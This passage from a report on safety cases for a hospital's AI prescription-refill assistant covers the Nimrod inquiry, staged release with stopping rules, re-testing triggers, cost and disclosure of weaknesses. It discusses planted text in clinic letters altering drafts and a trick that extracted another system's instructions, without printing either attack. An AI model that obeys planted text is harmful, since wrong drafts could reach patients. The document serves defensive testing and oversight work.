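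Claims that depend on the model's own behaviour are harder to support. According to *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), the field is least equipped to argue that an AI system will behave properly even where nothing constrains it. The committee should therefore claim less about chest pain than about planted letters. It can write that the assistant missed no emergency in 300 varied attempts, that the true miss rate could still be 1 per cent, and that a nurse will read every conversation that mentions a worrying symptom.

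Stating the rate also helps with a weakness in existing practice. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) points out that conventional clinical safety methods assume stable and repeatable logic. If a system can give different answers to the same input, a "test passed" entry in the hazard log is little evidence that it would pass again.

The best-known criticism of safety cases comes from the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to the inquiry's report as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). The report called it "a lamentable job from start to finish".

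Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, says in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the aircraft's manufacturer wrote the safety case without the crews and engineers who operated the plane, few of whom knew the case existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly closed or reduced. He blames a culture of "paper safety" and says safety cases had become dangerous because they gave people false confidence. The problem was not confined to the military, since an earlier inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove had heard many of the same complaints.

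Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. He said they should be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk, and that the organisation running the equipment should write them with its front-line staff. He also endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, that a safety case should argue that the risks are under control rather than that the system is safe.

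This is a good answer to bad writing, but it doesn't fully deal with self-deception. Many people involved with the Nimrod assumed it was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and an in-house author could have assumed the same. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* records that another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser, but this independence on paper did not help. Attack results make self-deception harder because they do not depend on what the author expects. Counting the open risks on the day of signing, rather than just renaming the document, might have saved the Nimrod.

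The refill assistant's case should start with a list of open risks, each with an owner. Pharmacists and nurses should help write the case, and one colleague who wasn't involved in writing it should have the job of arguing against it. It should link to the evidence and run to no more than about 15 pages, because the people who answer patients' calls probably won't read anything longer.

### Limited release and the stopping rule

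A limited release can expose problems that earlier stages did not. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, gave half its clinicians a tool that warns of possible errors and ran it silently for the other half. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with the tool. Staff who watched clinicians at work also found that the warnings often came too late, because the software slowed down when many people used it at once. Testing before the release had not revealed this.

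The hospital has to decide in advance what would end a release. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) had a physician watch every patient's chat live. The physician had to step in if the patient seemed at risk of harming someone, became very distressed by the conversation or asked to stop, or if the conversation could lead to clinical harm. Having a physician watch every chat is too expensive for thousands of patients but suitable for the first few dozen.

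The refill assistant starts with 500 of the hospital's 25,000 patients. Each patient sends about four requests a year, so the assistant writes about 500 drafts in three months, and a second pharmacist checks every one. The hospital stops the release at once if a wrong drug or dose reaches a patient, if planted text changes a draft, or if the assistant fails to refer an emergency for help. It also stops if pharmacists find three serious errors in the drafts, even if nobody was harmed.

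The threshold of three serious errors is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. If the true rate is one serious error per thousand drafts, the chance of three or more in 500 drafts is about 1.4 per cent. If the rate is ten per thousand, the chance is about 88 per cent. But a rate of five per thousand would trigger the rule less than half the time, so the hospital should not go straight from 500 patients to 25,000.

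The next step is a three-month release to 5,000 patients. Checking 5,000 drafts at two minutes each takes a pharmacist about 13 hours a week. If the release stops at 12 serious errors, a system with the accepted error rate would be stopped by chance in about one of every 200 such releases, while a system with five serious errors per thousand drafts would almost certainly be stopped. The assistant opens to everyone only if it stays below the limit and meets the other conditions. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) also makes each step depend on criteria fixed in advance, whereas Utah's agreement with Doctronic set the number of reviews but no passing score.

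It must also be practical to stop the system. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends testing a fallback before the pilot begins. For the refill assistant, staff would rehearse a day of taking requests by telephone, and a named pharmacist would have authority to switch the assistant off without asking the developer. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system whenever required inputs are missing, so the assistant should stop drafting if it cannot access the prescription record.

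Duke set numerical conditions for the prompts that Scout's users save and share. A prompt for up to five people needs a success rate above 85 per cent for accuracy, completeness and relevance in at least five patient cases. One for 6 to 20 people needs at least 30 evaluated runs. Of 752 saved prompts, two had received approval for the whole health system. These thresholds are low, since even 30 runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of 10 per cent. Yeh and colleagues say nobody has independently validated them. They are more defensible for Scout than they would be for the refill assistant, because a clinician using Scout can click on a citation and check it.

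The evaluations were still useful. Clinicians who assessed a prompt for discharge summaries noticed that the model sometimes added up doses wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only people who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. Duke corrected the prompt before any of these summaries entered a patient's chart.

### What triggers a new test

The safety case describes one configuration used by one group of people, so the hospital should list in advance which changes would require the case to be reviewed again. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that suppliers release new model versions, organisations adjust their instructions, and document collections change. The pathology paper adds changes to interfaces and permissions.

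| Trigger | Example for the refill assistant | What the hospital repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Changed model | The supplier replaces the version the hospital tested | All four sets of attacks with new wordings, the legitimate requests and two weeks in shadow |
| Changed instructions or filter | The developer softens the tone of refusals | The stored tests, plus new attacks on the behaviour that changed |
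| New tool or source of text | The assistant starts to read letters from a fourth clinic | Document review of the new route, then attacks through it |
| New user group | The hospital offers the assistant in Spanish | Attacks and legitimate requests written by Spanish speakers, then a new limited release |
| Incident | A wrong dose reaches a patient, or another hospital reports a successful attack | Suspension of the affected function, repair, new attacks and a review of every claim that relied on the failed control |
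| Time | A year passes without any other trigger | A fresh attack by testers who know the current methods |

Some tests should run before every update, however small. In May 2026 Duke discovered that part of Scout could fail midway and leave the model to write an answer without evidence. The team moved the evidence check to just before the final answer. It also added two automatic tests that run before each new version and confirm that Scout cannot answer without evidence.

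Monitoring can also trigger re-evaluation. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes arrangements in which a change in operating conditions prompts the collection of new evidence and a new safety evaluation. There is little evidence that hospitals do this reliably. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found many calls for clear ownership and rules for retiring models, but few studies of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire them in practice.

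### Cost, delay, conflicts of interest and disclosure

**Cost to small developers.** Testing the refill assistant takes 5,200 conversations, including attacks, retests and legitimate requests. If two clinicians each spend three minutes grading every conversation, they need 520 hours, or $52,000 at $100 an hour. That is a serious expense for a company with five employees, though an AI grader could do much of the grading if clinicians checked a sample. For comparison, Duke's estimated model fees for Scout were about $131,000 over 11 months.

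Hospitals that buy the same product could share the cost of one test and pay separately only for testing what differs between them, such as the clinics whose letters the assistant reads. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* proposes public red-teaming exercises, since most people with the necessary skills work for the large AI companies. The exercises it describes tested meal planners and office software, so they would have to change a good deal to be useful for medicine. A small developer can reduce testing costs most by building a product with less to attack, such as a chatbot that reads no outside letters and therefore needs no tests of planted letters.

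A staged release delays a useful tool, but some people can use it before the full rollout. If the file takes four weeks, the attacks and repairs eight, and the shadow period six, the first patients can use the refill assistant after about four months and all of them after about ten. Duke took about as long to go from the start of its trial to system-wide access, and 867 people had used Scout by then.

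Delay can still do harm, since Penda's clinicians made fewer errors with the tool. But a later randomised trial at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients and did not find that patients recovered better with the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could explain, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool was safe and improved clinical decisions. Delaying this tool by a few months would therefore have meant some worse decisions but no measurable difference in short-term outcomes. The balance could be different for a tool that detects strokes. A committee can shorten the later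 stages when the benefit is well established, but it should not skip the adversarial testing, which takes only weeks.

**Conflicts of interest.** Penda's experience also shows that results can depend heavily on who does the grading. Its own quality team reviewed 100 cases from the tool's first version and rated no response unsafe. The physicians who found harmful recommendations in 7.8 per cent of Kenyan records were probably assessing the same version, because Penda runs 16 clinics and was using it at the time. If 7.8 per cent of responses had been harmful by the team's standards, a sample of 100 would have contained no harmful responses only about once in 3,000 times. The difference must therefore come mainly from the graders' standards or from changes to the tool. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the later comparison of visits, took part in its analysis and selected the physicians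 who rated the errors, though these physicians did not know which visits had involved the tool.

Outside testers also have an interest in the results. A security company gains publicity from a dramatic failure, and a firm that wants repeat business gains from a mild report. The hospital can limit the influence of these interests by defining a serious failure before testing starts, paying the same fee whatever the result, and having clinicians from another hospital regrade a sample of the logs. Changing testers every year or two also helps, although new testers need time to learn the system.

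**Publishing weaknesses.** A published attack could help someone harm patients at every hospital that uses the same configuration. But those hospitals can't protect themselves against a weakness they don't know about. The testers should give the working attack only to the developer and the hospital, and the developer should immediately and privately warn its other customers. A general account can be published after the weakness is repaired. Yeh and colleagues published this kind of account of Scout's weaknesses, describing the type of trick that drew out its instructions but leaving out the trick's wording.

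The contract should also set a date after which the testers may publish a fault even if the developer has not fixed it. Otherwise, the developer can keep the fault quiet by never fixing it. Software security researchers commonly allow about 90 days. That is far too long to leave a function running when its fault could kill a patient, so the hospital should switch the function off on the day it learns of the fault.
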